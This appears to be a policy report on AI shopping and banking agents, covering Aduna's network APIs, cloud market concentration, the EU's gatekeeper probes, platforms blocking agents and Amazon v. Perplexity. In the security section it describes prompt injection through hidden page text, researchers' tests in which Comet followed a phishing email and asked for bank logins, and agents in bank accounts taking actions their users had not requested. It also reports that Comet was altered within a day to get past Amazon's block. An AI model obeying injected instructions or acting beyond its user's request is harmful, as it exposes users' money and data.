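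Aduna's customers are still mainly businesses fighting fraud. The October announcement mentions banks, online shops, healthcare and government services but no product for AI agents. API Evangelist's *Aduna*, an independent profile from July 2026, gives the company 21 points out of 100 for agent readiness and none for a Model Context Protocol server, a standard way for agents to connect to services. It found no public test environment or self-service sign-up, and the developer documentation is behind a login. The score reflects only what is publicly visible, so partners may have access to more. Even so, an agent provider has to contact Aduna or go through a reseller to connect.

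### One contract in place of many

An aggregator reduces the number of contracts needed to connect software companies with mobile operators. If 15 software companies each wanted access to 40 operators, they would need 600 separate agreements. With one aggregator, they would need 55, one for each company and each operator. Adding another operator would require 15 more agreements without the aggregator and one with it. The technical work also shrinks, because each company builds one connection instead of 40. At the launch, Deutsche Telekom's *Global telecom leaders join forces to redefine the industry with network APIs* argued that it had been impractical for developers to integrate hundreds of operators individually.

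The saving matters most to small companies. A global bank can afford a team to negotiate with operators, but a start-up probably can't, and a fraud check that works for only a third of the start-up's customers isn't much use. Companies still need permission even when they use an aggregator. Vonage's registry handles the applications, but the operators decide whether to approve them.

Operators also have a commercial reason to own the aggregator. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated in 2024, as quoted by IEEE ComSoc, that network APIs could bring in $10 billion to $30 billion over five to seven years, plus $100 billion to $300 billion in related connectivity and computing revenue. Under the existing market structure, McKinsey expected operators to lose up to two-thirds of the value to others such as cloud providers and API aggregators. Owning half of Aduna lets the operators keep some of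 that money.

It could also let them set common terms. Aduna brings together companies that compete for the same subscribers, including AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon in the United States. Computer Weekly's *MWC 2025 Bouygues Telecom Free join Aduna network API project* (2025) reported that Bouygues Telecom and Free joined alongside Orange in France. TM Forum's *Aduna expands partnerships to drive network API supply and demand* reports that in Japan, Aduna added agreements with SoftBank and NTT DOCOMO after its tie-up with KDDI. Canada's three national operators, Bell, Rogers and TELUS, have gone further and jointly own EnStream, which Vonage describes as the country's "unified gateway" for secure telecom data. Aduna gets its Canadian access through EnStream.

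Each mobile operator has a monopoly on facts about its own subscribers. Verizon can't tell a bank when an AT&T customer changed SIM cards, so competition between operators doesn't hold down the price of a SIM-swap check. A common venture such as Aduna could weaken the other pressures on price. An operator acting alone might offer cheap checks to attract developers, or be the first to accept AI agents as customers. If Aduna set one price and one list of permitted uses, no operator would gain by offering better terms. Aduna could also shut an application out of every network it connects, while a single operator can shut it out of only one.

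Aduna's owners promised at launch that its platform would be "open and non-discriminatory". The commitment is useful, but it doesn't specify what counts as discrimination or who would decide. In January 2023, Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Telefónica and Vodafone notified the European Commission of a similar joint venture, for digital advertising. In its *Mergers* statement, the Commission cleared the venture unconditionally, finding no greater risk of coordination because the four would still share extensive activities outside it. That gives buyers of network checks only limited reassurance, because only the operator knows when it issued a new SIM card, while advertisers have other ways to recognise an audience.

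### Ways around Aduna

Companies can still deal with operators directly. The GSMA template makes contracts non-exclusive, Orange documents its own interface, and Telefónica's *API Reference* lets developers create an app and get credentials for its operators' live networks. A start-up that needs to reach only Telefónica's Spanish customers has little need for Aduna.

Rival sellers include Twilio, which offers SIM-swap checks and silent network authentication, a form of number verification, under its own terms (Twilio, 2025). Infobip had more than 800 direct connections to operators when it became an Aduna partner, according to Aduna's *Newsroom*, but a connection built for text messages doesn't necessarily give access to SIM records.

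The open CAMARA standard makes it easier to switch aggregators. A company that leaves Aduna for another seller using the same API definitions shouldn't have to rebuild its software from scratch. But operators don't have to serve every aggregator that follows the standard. A rival to Aduna still needs contracts with them, and twelve of the largest operators own part of Aduna.

Some of the alternatives also lead back to the same companies. Infobip and Vonage resell Aduna's APIs, and Sinch calls Aduna a "preferred partner". Deutsche Telekom's *Network Registry* documentation sends developers through Vonage's registration process, so even developers who approach the operator deal with an Ericsson company. Measuring concentration requires counting substitutes for Aduna, which should include checking whether each seller has its own agreements with operators.

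Businesses can also do without the operator's data. A bank can use an authentication app, a physical security key or a call to the customer. These alternatives limit what any operator or aggregator can charge for fraud checks. Companies running drones or remotely driven vehicles have fewer alternatives when they need better service from the network they already use.

None of the contracts, developer guides and industry reports cited here documents a case in which Aduna or an operator refused an agent provider or charged a rival more, so the concern rests on how the market is structured. Vonage's registry has a "rejected" status, so refusals are possible, but applicants see their status in a private account. Prices are negotiated privately and arbitration is confidential, so an unfair refusal could easily go unnoticed. An agent provider that suspects one could apply through Aduna, a rival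 aggregator and the operator directly, then compare the answers, prices and reasons.

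## Measuring whether a provider is a chokepoint

If Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare or Aduna refused to serve an agent, the damage would depend on what else the agent could use and how soon it could switch. Anyone can work that out before a refusal happens, in five steps. Market concentration comes last because market shares are the easiest numbers to find but also the easiest to misread on their own.

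1. Define what the agent needs, as narrowly as its task does.
2. List the substitutes, and check that they don't depend on the same provider.
3. Find out what switching costs and how long it takes.
4. See whether customers already use several providers at once.
5. Compute how concentrated the market is.

### An agent that runs on Amazon's cloud

Suppose a start-up runs a flight-rebooking agent on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider in the EU. "Cloud computing" is too broad a description of what the start-up needs. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) separates infrastructure services, which supply raw processing, storage and networking, from platform services, which help customers build and run applications on top. Many firms can rent the start-up a virtual machine with a browser, but if it built its agent with platform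 tools that only AWS sells, it has no ready replacement for those tools.

A provider often has fewer real substitutes than it appears to. The CMA considers platform suppliers a limited constraint on infrastructure providers because, although there are many of them, their services rely on someone's infrastructure. A start-up that moves from AWS to a platform running on AWS still depends on AWS. Likewise, a customer that buys Aduna's network checks through a reseller still depends on Aduna. For some agents, the user's own computer is a real substitute, as OpenClaw's design shows.

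Fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider each year, according to the CMA. That doesn't prove that anyone is trapped, because satisfied customers also stay. The barriers to switching are better evidence. Providers charge egress fees for moving data out, their features and interfaces differ, and staff trained on one cloud can't easily work on another.

AWS says it has waived switching fees since 2024 for customers who leave entirely, and EU law will ban them from 12 January 2027. In TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees*, the French provider OVHcloud, which would gain from more switching, cites proprietary data formats and applications built around one provider's services as remaining obstacles. An agent provider that stores mostly logins and preferences has little data to move, so rebuilding its software will probably cost far more than the fees did. It also has to compare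 how long this takes with how long it can survive offline, since a start-up whose users will leave in a week can't wait three months to migrate.

Amazon's *Why applying the DMA to cloud would regulate away EU competitiveness* cites a Deloitte figure that more than 70% of European customers use multiple providers. The CMA found the practice uncommon among small and medium-sized customers, and found that even large ones generally concentrate their spending on one main provider. Both can be right. A company with its website on AWS and its office software on Microsoft's Azure uses two clouds but may be unable to move either job quickly. The start-up should therefore check whether the same agent could run on both clouds, and the surest way is to start a copy on the second and time it.

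### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which the CMA's *Appendix D* defines as the sum of the squares of the market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten firms with 10% each score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 30% adds 900 points, while six firms with 5% each add 150 in total. The US competition agencies, which use the index to review mergers, call a market above 1,800 "highly concentrated". A market of five equal firms would be above that threshold, at 2,000, and a market of six would be below it, at 1,667.

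TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* puts AWS at 30% of the European cloud market and Azure at 25%, which together contribute 30² + 25² = 1,525 points. If many tiny firms share the remaining 45%, they add almost nothing. No other firm is larger than Azure, so the total is highest if one firm has 25% and another has 20%, which adds 25² + 20² = 1,025 points and brings the total to 2,550. The US mark lies between 1,525 and 2,550, so the two shares aren't enough to tell whether the market passes it.

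Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) narrows the range. It puts the combined European share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 70%, which leaves about 15% for Google, and the shares of the largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, at 2% each. Google adds 225 points, for a total of 1,750, and the remaining firms can add at most about 250. The total could therefore still fall on either side of the threshold, and the calculation combines two sets of figures that may define the market differently.

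The definition matters a good deal. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* gives worldwide shares of 28% for AWS, 21% for Azure and 14% for Google in early 2026. For the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, the CMA put AWS and Microsoft at 30–40% each in infrastructure services, but at 10–20% and 20–30% in platform services, with Google at 5–10% in both. An older study by the Dutch competition authority, ACM's *Market study cloud services*, gave AWS and Azure 35–40% each in both. These are the lowest and highest totals that the published shares allow:

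| Market | Index |
|---|---|
| Worldwide cloud, early 2026 | 1,421 to 1,894 |
| European cloud, using only the AWS and Azure shares | 1,525 to 2,550 |
| European cloud, with Google at about 15% | 1,750 to 2,000 |
| Infrastructure services, UK and EEA, 2024 | 1,825 to 3,400 |
| Platform services, UK and EEA, 2024 | 525 to 1,800 |
| Infrastructure and platform services, older Dutch study | at least 2,450 |

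Infrastructure exceeds the US threshold even on the lowest figures, while platform services don't exceed it even on the highest, although the region, year and leading firms are the same. Someone arguing that the cloud market is competitive, or that it isn't, can therefore choose a definition that supports their case. The start-up needs a plain virtual machine, which suggests that infrastructure is the right definition here.

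The index can also improve without making it easier for customers to switch providers. The European Commission wants European cloud providers to double their share of the European market from about 15% to 30% by 2035 (Agence Europe, *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*). If every foreign provider lost the same proportion of its share, the three largest would contribute about 1,200 points to the index instead of 1,750, but an agent built on AWS's own tools would be as hard to move as before.

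### Why market share understates an agent's dependence

The start-up chose AWS and can leave it, however slowly, but it has no say over which security services protect the websites its agent visits.

Cloudflare's 20% or so of web domains would add only about 400 points to the index, but an agent could still meet a provider of that size in most of its tasks. Suppose a task needs five websites and each has a 20% chance, independently of the others, of being behind the same provider. The chance that none of the five is behind it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the agent will meet that provider at least once in about 67% of such tasks. With ten sites the figure is 89%.

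That is the chance of meeting the provider, and most of the time the site's own settings will let the agent through or not. If the provider itself refused the agent everywhere, 67% of these tasks would hit a block. Whether the block ruins the task depends on how many of the sites the agent can do without:

| Task | What would stop it | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Change a ticket on one airline's site | Refusal at that site | 20% |
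| Compare fares on five sites, all of them needed | Refusal at any of the five | 67% |
| Buy a kettle from any one of five shops | Refusal at all five | 0.03% |

The sites an agent visits for a single task rarely choose their security providers independently. Five small hotels in one resort may have hired the same web designer, who put them all behind the same service. If the five always shared a provider, the chance that at least one used Cloudflare would be 20%, down from 67% if they chose independently, but the chance that all five did would rise from 0.03% to 20%. Agents would be blocked less often, but a block would be more likely to cover every site in the task. Real tasks lie somewhere between independent choices and a provider that is always shared.

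The 20% is a crude figure too. It counts domains, so a hobby site counts as much as a national airline's, and the largest sites can afford to run their own defences or buy them from several firms. An agent provider can get a better measure by counting how many of the sites its users request most are behind each security service.

Mobile networks can also look more competitive than they are. Only the traveller's own operator can answer a SIM-swap check, so the index for that check is 10,000 no matter how many operators the country has.

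### What outages reveal

An outage at a large provider briefly shows the public who depends on it. In October 2025, an AWS disruption lasted roughly 15 hours and affected Apple, McDonald's and Epic Games, according to a news report republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. An Azure failure the same month took down check-in systems at Alaska Airlines and disrupted voting in the Scottish Parliament.

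On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare caused X, ChatGPT and many other services to fail for several hours. A file used by its bot management system, which scores how likely a visitor is to be automated, grew past its size limit and crashed the software that carries customers' traffic. On part of the network, traffic kept flowing but the system scored every visitor as a bot, so sites that blocked bots also blocked people. On 5 December, a different fault interrupted some of Cloudflare's traffic for about 25 minutes.

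Outages often expose dependence that no contract records. When a Microsoft outage disrupted check-in at Alaska Airlines, the passengers had no dealings with Microsoft, and neither would an agent checking in for them. Outages are therefore a useful check on the list of substitutes, because two supposed alternatives that go down together probably share a supplier.

Outages are a poor measure of a provider's power to exclude. An outage hits everybody, and the provider loses money and reputation until it ends, whereas a refusal can single out one agent, last for years and cost the provider almost nothing. Outages can also exaggerate dependence, because many customers who wait out a 15-hour failure could move to another cloud with a few months' notice. They can understate it too. A start-up that keeps copies of its agent in several AWS regions may keep running when one region fails, but it would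 lose every copy if AWS closed its account.

A firm that only rents processing and storage to an airline can't easily block one agent while serving everyone else, but a bot verification service does this routinely. An outage at either would make the airline's site look equally unavailable.

### The EU's test for gatekeepers

EU legislators tried to avoid long disputes about market power by writing numerical thresholds into the Digital Markets Act. A company meets the size test if its yearly EU turnover was at least €7.5 billion in each of the past three financial years or, according to PYMNTS's *EU Opens Trio of Cloud Market Probes Targeting Amazon and Microsoft* (2025), if its market value reached €75 billion. Its service must also have at least 45 million end users and 10,000 business users in the EU, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon and Microsoft Cloud Businesses Could Face Greater EU Regulation*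 (2026). A company that meets these thresholds, none of which is a market share, is presumed to be a gatekeeper unless it can show otherwise.

Amazon and Microsoft are easily large enough to meet the Digital Markets Act's size test, but their cloud services fail its test on users. The Act explicitly covers cloud computing. But its method for counting users doesn't fit cloud providers, because they sell to businesses and don't connect them with consumers, as Tech Policy Press' *Can Europe's Digital Markets Act and Data Act Rein in Cloud Hyperscalers* explains.

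It also has a second route, which lets the Commission investigate a service that misses the thresholds. The Commission has to find that the company has a significant impact on the EU market and an entrenched and durable position, and that the service is an important gateway between businesses and end users. The evidence it weighs includes the provider's size, network effects, lock-in and switching costs. The first four steps above would also produce much of this evidence. The Commission used this route in 2024 to designate Apple's operating system for the iPad.

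On 18 November 2025, the day of Cloudflare's failure, the European Commission opened separate investigations into AWS and Azure (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025)). It planned to finish within 12 months (*Microsoft and Amazon face EU cloud computing probe under DMA* (2025)). On 25 June 2026, it reached the preliminary view that both services should be designated under the DMA, citing their vast and entrenched user bases, lock-in and high switching costs (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026)). It also said that AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor in customers' choice of cloud. A year earlier, the CMA had found that AI played only a limited role in that choice, though it expected the role to grow.

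By 30 November 2026 the Commission had not yet adopted a final decision. In a Reuters story carried by CNA, two people with direct knowledge of the matter said to expect one within weeks.

### The objections, and what designation would change

Amazon argues that a cloud is not a gateway because a company supplying processing or storage can't see what its customers offer to their own users and doesn't decide which businesses reach which consumers. Many customers use the cloud only for internal work such as accounting. The argument is persuasive for an agent visiting a website hosted on AWS, since AWS usually has no part in deciding whether the site admits it. It is much weaker for a start-up whose agent runs on AWS, because everyone who uses that agent reaches it through Amazon's machines, and Amazon sells agents too.

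Amazon also says that the EU's Data Act already deals with switching, portability and interoperability. This complaint about duplication is fair, but the Digital Markets Act would also limit self-preferencing, where a company favours its own services over rivals'.

It also cites the CMA's choice not to designate AWS under the UK's similar regime. That choice was about remedies. The CMA's 2025 investigation concluded that AWS and Microsoft each held significant market power and recommended that the CMA prioritise investigating both for designation. In March 2026 the CMA instead relied on voluntary steps by the two companies on egress fees and interoperability, subject to review, and decided to investigate Microsoft's business software, launching the case in May. By October it had concluded that further actions could improve choice for UK customers, according to the CMA's *Business software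 and cloud services* (2026).

Microsoft complains that the Commission has left out Google. A spokesperson quoted by Foo, in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules*, said that ignoring Google Cloud and Gemini "will tilt the market in a harmful way". Microsoft has an obvious interest in saying so, but CISPE (2026), a trade body for European cloud providers that welcomed the findings, calls the omission "a structural flaw". Google's smaller share is a reason to start with the other two, but it doesn't help an agent provider locked in to Google's tools.

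American critics object to designating providers through this kind of investigation. ITIF's *EU's Designation of AWS and Azure as Core Platform Services Escalates Weaponization* (2026), a statement from a technology policy think tank, accuses the Commission of stretching its authority with subjective criteria. NetChoice's *When the Rules Don’t Fit, Europe Rewrites Them*, from a technology industry group, says the Commission has to get around its own rules. The charge of rewriting the rules is wrong, because the Act provides for such investigations. The complaint about subjective criteria is better founded, because they make designation harder to predict. A company can count its users in advance, but it can't calculate whether the Commission will find it "entrenched".

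If the Commission confirms its findings, Amazon and Microsoft will have six months to comply. Their duties will include interoperability, data portability and limits on self-preferencing, and Reuters' sources expect further conditions that they declined to describe. *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. Fines so far have been much smaller, with The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU’s tech* listing €500 million for Apple, €200 million for Meta and €890 million for Google.

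For the start-up, these duties would mainly make it cheaper and quicker to leave AWS, which would weaken the chokepoint without requiring AWS to accept any particular customer. They wouldn't apply to the security service in front of the airline's website, because neither investigation covers Cloudflare. It is also uncertain whether the Act's existing obligations work for cloud computing, and the Commission opened a third investigation in November 2025 to find out.

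## Testing the reasons a platform gives for blocking agents

A refusal does more harm when the platform is a chokepoint, but that doesn't settle whether the refusal is justified. A bank might block a hijacked agent to protect a customer's savings, while a shop might block agents because they ignore its adverts, and both can say they are protecting customers.

### Who has refused, and who has opened

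Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Amazon was blocking the crawler that gathers training data for ChatGPT, and that it then also blocked the agent that fetches live pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question. Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. The large American banks followed in a single week of October. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) describes their measures, and UA.News' *Yelp, Delta and banks restrict AI agents on their services* covers several other industries.

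| Platform | What it refuses | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Shopping by outside agents | Shopping in person or with Amazon's own assistant |
| JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup | Agents that log in as the customer | Reading some account data through approved connectors |
| Charles Schwab | Unauthorised agents, including Muse | Read-only connections, still in development |
| Wells Fargo | Nothing outright | Agents, at the customer's own risk |
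| Delta | Booking by agents | Booking in person |
| United | Agents without written permission | Accessibility tools |
| Yelp | Agents outside its paid data licence | Agents that take part in it |

Users also report that some agents can no longer use Amtrak and Cars.com, though general bot protection may be the cause.

Slack changed its terms in 2025 to stop other firms copying customers' messages in bulk through its API, and SAP has also restricted outside agents. In China, ByteDance previewed a phone in December 2025 on which its Doubao assistant operated other apps by reading the screen and tapping. Users were logged out of WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, and ByteDance switched off the assistant's control of the app. Tencent attributed the logouts to its existing security checks.

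Other companies allow agents. Shopify has opened its network of online shops to them, and Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy let Muse buy from their sites. Meta says it would rather agree terms with businesses than confront them, though it has barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp. In The Journal, Dempsey worries that such deals will leave people with agents that can only search within a network of corporate partners.

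### The security case

An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks to the bank just like the customer. It has the customer's full permissions and leaves no separate record of what it did. Sharing the login also defeats multi-factor authentication, the extra check meant to show that the customer is present. If the agent sends money to the wrong person, the bank can't easily tell whether the customer, the agent or a thief was responsible.

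Someone else may also take control of the agent. In an attack called prompt injection, a web page or email contains text that the agent mistakes for instructions from its user. A fare comparison page could carry hidden text telling the agent to forward the traveller's booking emails. Researchers at Brave Software and LayerX found several serious weaknesses in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, between August and October 2025. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* (2025), Comet also followed an obvious phishing email to a malicious site and prompted its user for bank login details. These were researchers' tests, so they show that the attacks work but not how often criminals use them.

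There is less evidence of harm in real accounts. Axios reported in October 2026 that some agents inside bank accounts had tried to do things their users hadn't asked for, and that some had contacted call centres. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that no confirmed report shows a customer losing money this way. Morgan Stanley blocks outside agents, but its spokesperson said the bank had not seen any rogue ones on its platforms. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, put the number of blocked attempts at 10 to 20 a week, which is small for a firm with millions of customers.

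Banks can reasonably act before losses occur, because a customer may never recover money sent to a fraudster. The wider threat is also growing. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

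That report supports stronger defences more than it supports banning customers' agents. Criminals don't ask for permission, so a ban on Muse doesn't stop them. A ban does help the bank detect attacks, because if no honest customer logs in with software, the bank can treat every automated login as an attack. This is a good argument for a bank, where automated logins are still rare, but it will get weaker if millions of customers start using agents. The bank would then be locking out mostly honest people, and some of them would switch to agents that are better at passing for human.

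### Server load, other people's data and lost income

Amazon's complaint against Perplexity describes some of the costs that agents impose. Amazon's engineers spent time working out how to tell Comet from ordinary shoppers. The company also has to filter out agents' visits before billing advertisers, who pay only when people see their ads. Amazon put its total damages at "well in excess of $260,000". Its advertising revenue in 2025 was $68.6 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*. That is about $130,000 a minute, so $260,000 equals about two minutes of advertising revenue.

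Server load is a better reason to block crawlers that copy a whole catalogue than to block an agent that buys one kettle, since the agent probably loads about as many pages as its user would have. If load were the problem, limiting requests would solve it.

The privacy of people other than an agent's user gets less attention than it deserves. Muse can read a customer's Amazon order history, which may include the names and addresses of people who were sent gifts. In a messaging app, an agent can read messages from people who never agreed to it. The known incidents mostly concern agents' own users, such as the one whose address Muse leaked online, according to Engadget. But even without a leak, the lack of consent justifies limits on what an agent may read and keep, though it doesn't justify stopping an agent from sending a message that its user has dictated.

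Platforms rarely say in public that they block agents to protect their income. But Perplexity has said that Amazon dislikes AI agents because they "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising, according to The Indian Express. The worry for banks is that agents could move household money out of current accounts paying about 0.1% into alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%, as the economist Torsten Slok has warned. A customer with $10,000 would then earn $330 to $500 a year instead of about $10. By one estimate, this could cost American banks $47 billion a year.

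Some complaints about agents mix the customer's interest with the platform's. Amazon says that an agent may miss the best price or fail to add an item to a delivery already on its way, which would be a loss to the customer. It also says that agents bypass its personalised pages, but those pages include adverts that a customer may prefer not to see.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The dispute began in November 2024, when Amazon found that Perplexity was buying goods for its subscribers through Amazon Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon says Perplexity agreed to stop using agents in the store until the two companies had reached terms. In July 2025, Perplexity launched Comet, whose optional Assistant can shop inside the user's own Amazon account.

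Comet runs on the user's computer and fetches pages from Amazon as any browser does. When the user asks for a product, the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. The browser carries out those instructions, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that the appeal judges found this description consistent with both companies' accounts.

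Comet sent Amazon the same user-agent string as Google's Chrome browser, so Amazon couldn't easily tell when the Assistant was in control. Perplexity argued that a user's agent inherits the user's permissions, which would leave it nothing separate to declare. Perplexity also had a practical reason for not identifying the Assistant, because an identifying string would have let Amazon block it, and Amazon had already told Perplexity that its agents weren't welcome (The National Law Review, 2026).

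Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got round it. Amazon sued on 4 November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet* reports that she found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On that view, a shopper's permission isn't enough if Amazon has refused the agent. The order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data it had collected. The judge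 declined Perplexity's request to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond. Perplexity appealed the next day, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction while it considered the case (PPC Land).

A panel of three judges threw out the injunction on 4 August. The Act punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the Supreme Court has read access to mean entering a computer system. The panel held that the shopper had entered Amazon's system with the help of the Assistant, which it called "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It held that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not mean that Perplexity itself had entered Amazon's servers.

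Amazon had relied on an earlier case, Facebook v. Power Ventures, which Power Ventures lost after its systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook. The judges said that case was different because the messages hadn't first passed through a user's machine. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They feared that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an AI assistant. Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason as its federal claim.

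The panel also weighed the harm on each side. It found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing and its evidence of irreparable harm weak and abstract, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The panel made these findings on an early record, and they don't establish that Comet was safe.

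The court refused to reconsider on 10 September. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeal judges (Constantin 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had narrowed the lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling depended on how Comet works on a user's own computer, so how it works on iPhones and iPads may matter a good deal.

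### What the ruling leaves open

**Contract.** The Ninth Circuit panel said in a footnote that its decision "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" through terms of service. Amazon's message to Muse users cites its Conditions of Use. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out that this agreement binds the shopper, while all of Amazon's stated complaints are about Meta. In his comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, internet law professor Eric Goldman says that if Perplexity isn't liable, its users may be. He worries that people could incur serious liability for not checking whether each site they visit allows their software.

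The August ruling removed one legal means of stopping agents, but it didn't order Amazon to admit any, and Amazon started blocking Muse less than seven weeks later. A platform that can recognise an agent can still block it without going to court, so the ruling helps agents most where the platform can't detect them.

**Agents that run on the provider's servers.** Muse and the cloud version of Dots reach Amazon from their providers' servers. Cooley warns that direct contact between the two companies' servers might still count as access by the provider. Two agents that buy the same kettle could therefore face different legal risks because their browsers run in different places. The distinction has some basis, since a provider that stores millions of customers' logins in its own cloud is a more tempting target for hackers than one that leaves them on customers' laptops.

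The provider could also be liable under other laws, including tort, the law of civil wrongs. Goldman recalls that Ticketmaster won a case in 2007 against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, with some continuing help from RMG. If that case is a guide, Amazon may still win on another legal theory.

### Do advertising-funded platforms have to resist?

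Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* that superplatforms' business model puts them in conflict with agents. They define a superplatform as a main gateway to other firms' goods or information, such as Google for search or Amazon for shopping. It earns money by holding people's attention and selling prominent places on the page. An agent goes straight to what its user wants, so the user doesn't see the adverts. The platform also loses its record of what people looked at and rejected, which it uses to improve its recommendations. Eventually sellers might pay the agent provider for prominence.

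Lin and colleagues then consider how a platform could respond. It could build its own agent, but Amazon's agent can't also book a taxi and a hotel, so users would still want a general one. It could charge for its API or close it, but that doesn't stop agents such as Comet and Muse, which click through the ordinary pages. Lin and colleagues forecast, without endorsing it, that a platform may come to see sabotage as rational. It could put content on its pages that confuses software but that people don't notice, so that agents fail and users go back to shopping by hand.

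The incentive they describe is real, but the evidence that it compels platforms to act is weaker. They cite the fall in Google's share of search to below 90% to show that agents already threaten platforms, but that is a small change with many possible causes. Their claim that clicking agents are hard to block is only partly right. Amazon recognised both Comet and Muse, although Perplexity got round its barrier in a day. A platform that can block agents openly has less need to sabotage them, but Cloudflare's plan to let sites feed false prices to unwanted bots comes close to the sabotage they predicted.

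Their theory would be in doubt if platforms that depend on advertising admitted rival agents for years, without payment, while those agents handled a large share of sales. It would also be in doubt if Amazon dropped its block as soon as Muse identified itself. Neither has happened, but agents still handle so few purchases that platforms haven't really had to choose between blocking them and keeping their business. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, says Amazon is unlikely to lose much business by blocking them in the short term.

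So far, platforms' refusals of agents don't closely match their dependence on advertising. Delta, United and the banks refuse agents even though they don't depend on adverts, while Walmart sells advertising on its site and has welcomed Muse. Shopify, which makes its money from the merchants who use its software, has more to gain from extra sales than to lose from unseen adverts. United's chief executive has voiced a broader fear of losing the direct relationship with the customer, which fits these cases better. A retailer trying to catch up with Amazon may fear that less, because an agent can bring it shoppers who would otherwise have gone to Amazon.

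In reply to critics, Lin and colleagues accept that platforms and agents can both profit from working together, and that sabotage is "a possible outcome, not an inevitable one". This makes the paper more plausible than its title, but it also means the theory can't show whether a platform has commercial reasons for a particular refusal, so investigators have to judge that from the platform's conduct.

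### Four questions for a mixed motive

Lin and colleagues suggest asking whether a platform's controls are narrowly tailored to a demonstrable risk or impair rival agents while sparing the platform's own. Four questions make this easier to check.

1. **Does the rule bind the platform's own agent?** A platform can supervise its own software more closely, so some difference in treatment is fair. But if the stated danger is hijacking by a malicious page, its own agent needs protection from that too.
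2. **Is there a milder safeguard?** Examples are read-only access, a spending limit, or a confirmation by the customer. The platform should be able to explain why these wouldn't work.
3. **Did the platform give notice and a way to appeal?** A provider that knows what is wrong can fix it. A platform that wants the problem fixed has a reason to explain it.
4. **Can a paying partner pass?** If a payment gets an agent in and nothing about its safety changes, safety wasn't the reason for keeping it out.

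No single answer proves a motive. Partners may, for instance, accept audits and liability as well as paying, and then the audit should count rather than the payment. The most useful question is how much of the block the security reason would justify by itself.

### JPMorgan Chase

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts on 13 October that outside agents were too risky for clients and the bank, and that there "could be thousands" of rogue ones. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* also quotes a spokeswoman who said the bank doesn't let third parties log in with customers' credentials because doing so isn't safe.

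JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents but is piloting its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). Outside agents threaten bank deposits because they could offer a similar service. JPMorgan can test, monitor and switch off Smart Cash but not Muse, so treating them differently is defensible, though it also gives the bank a commercial advantage.

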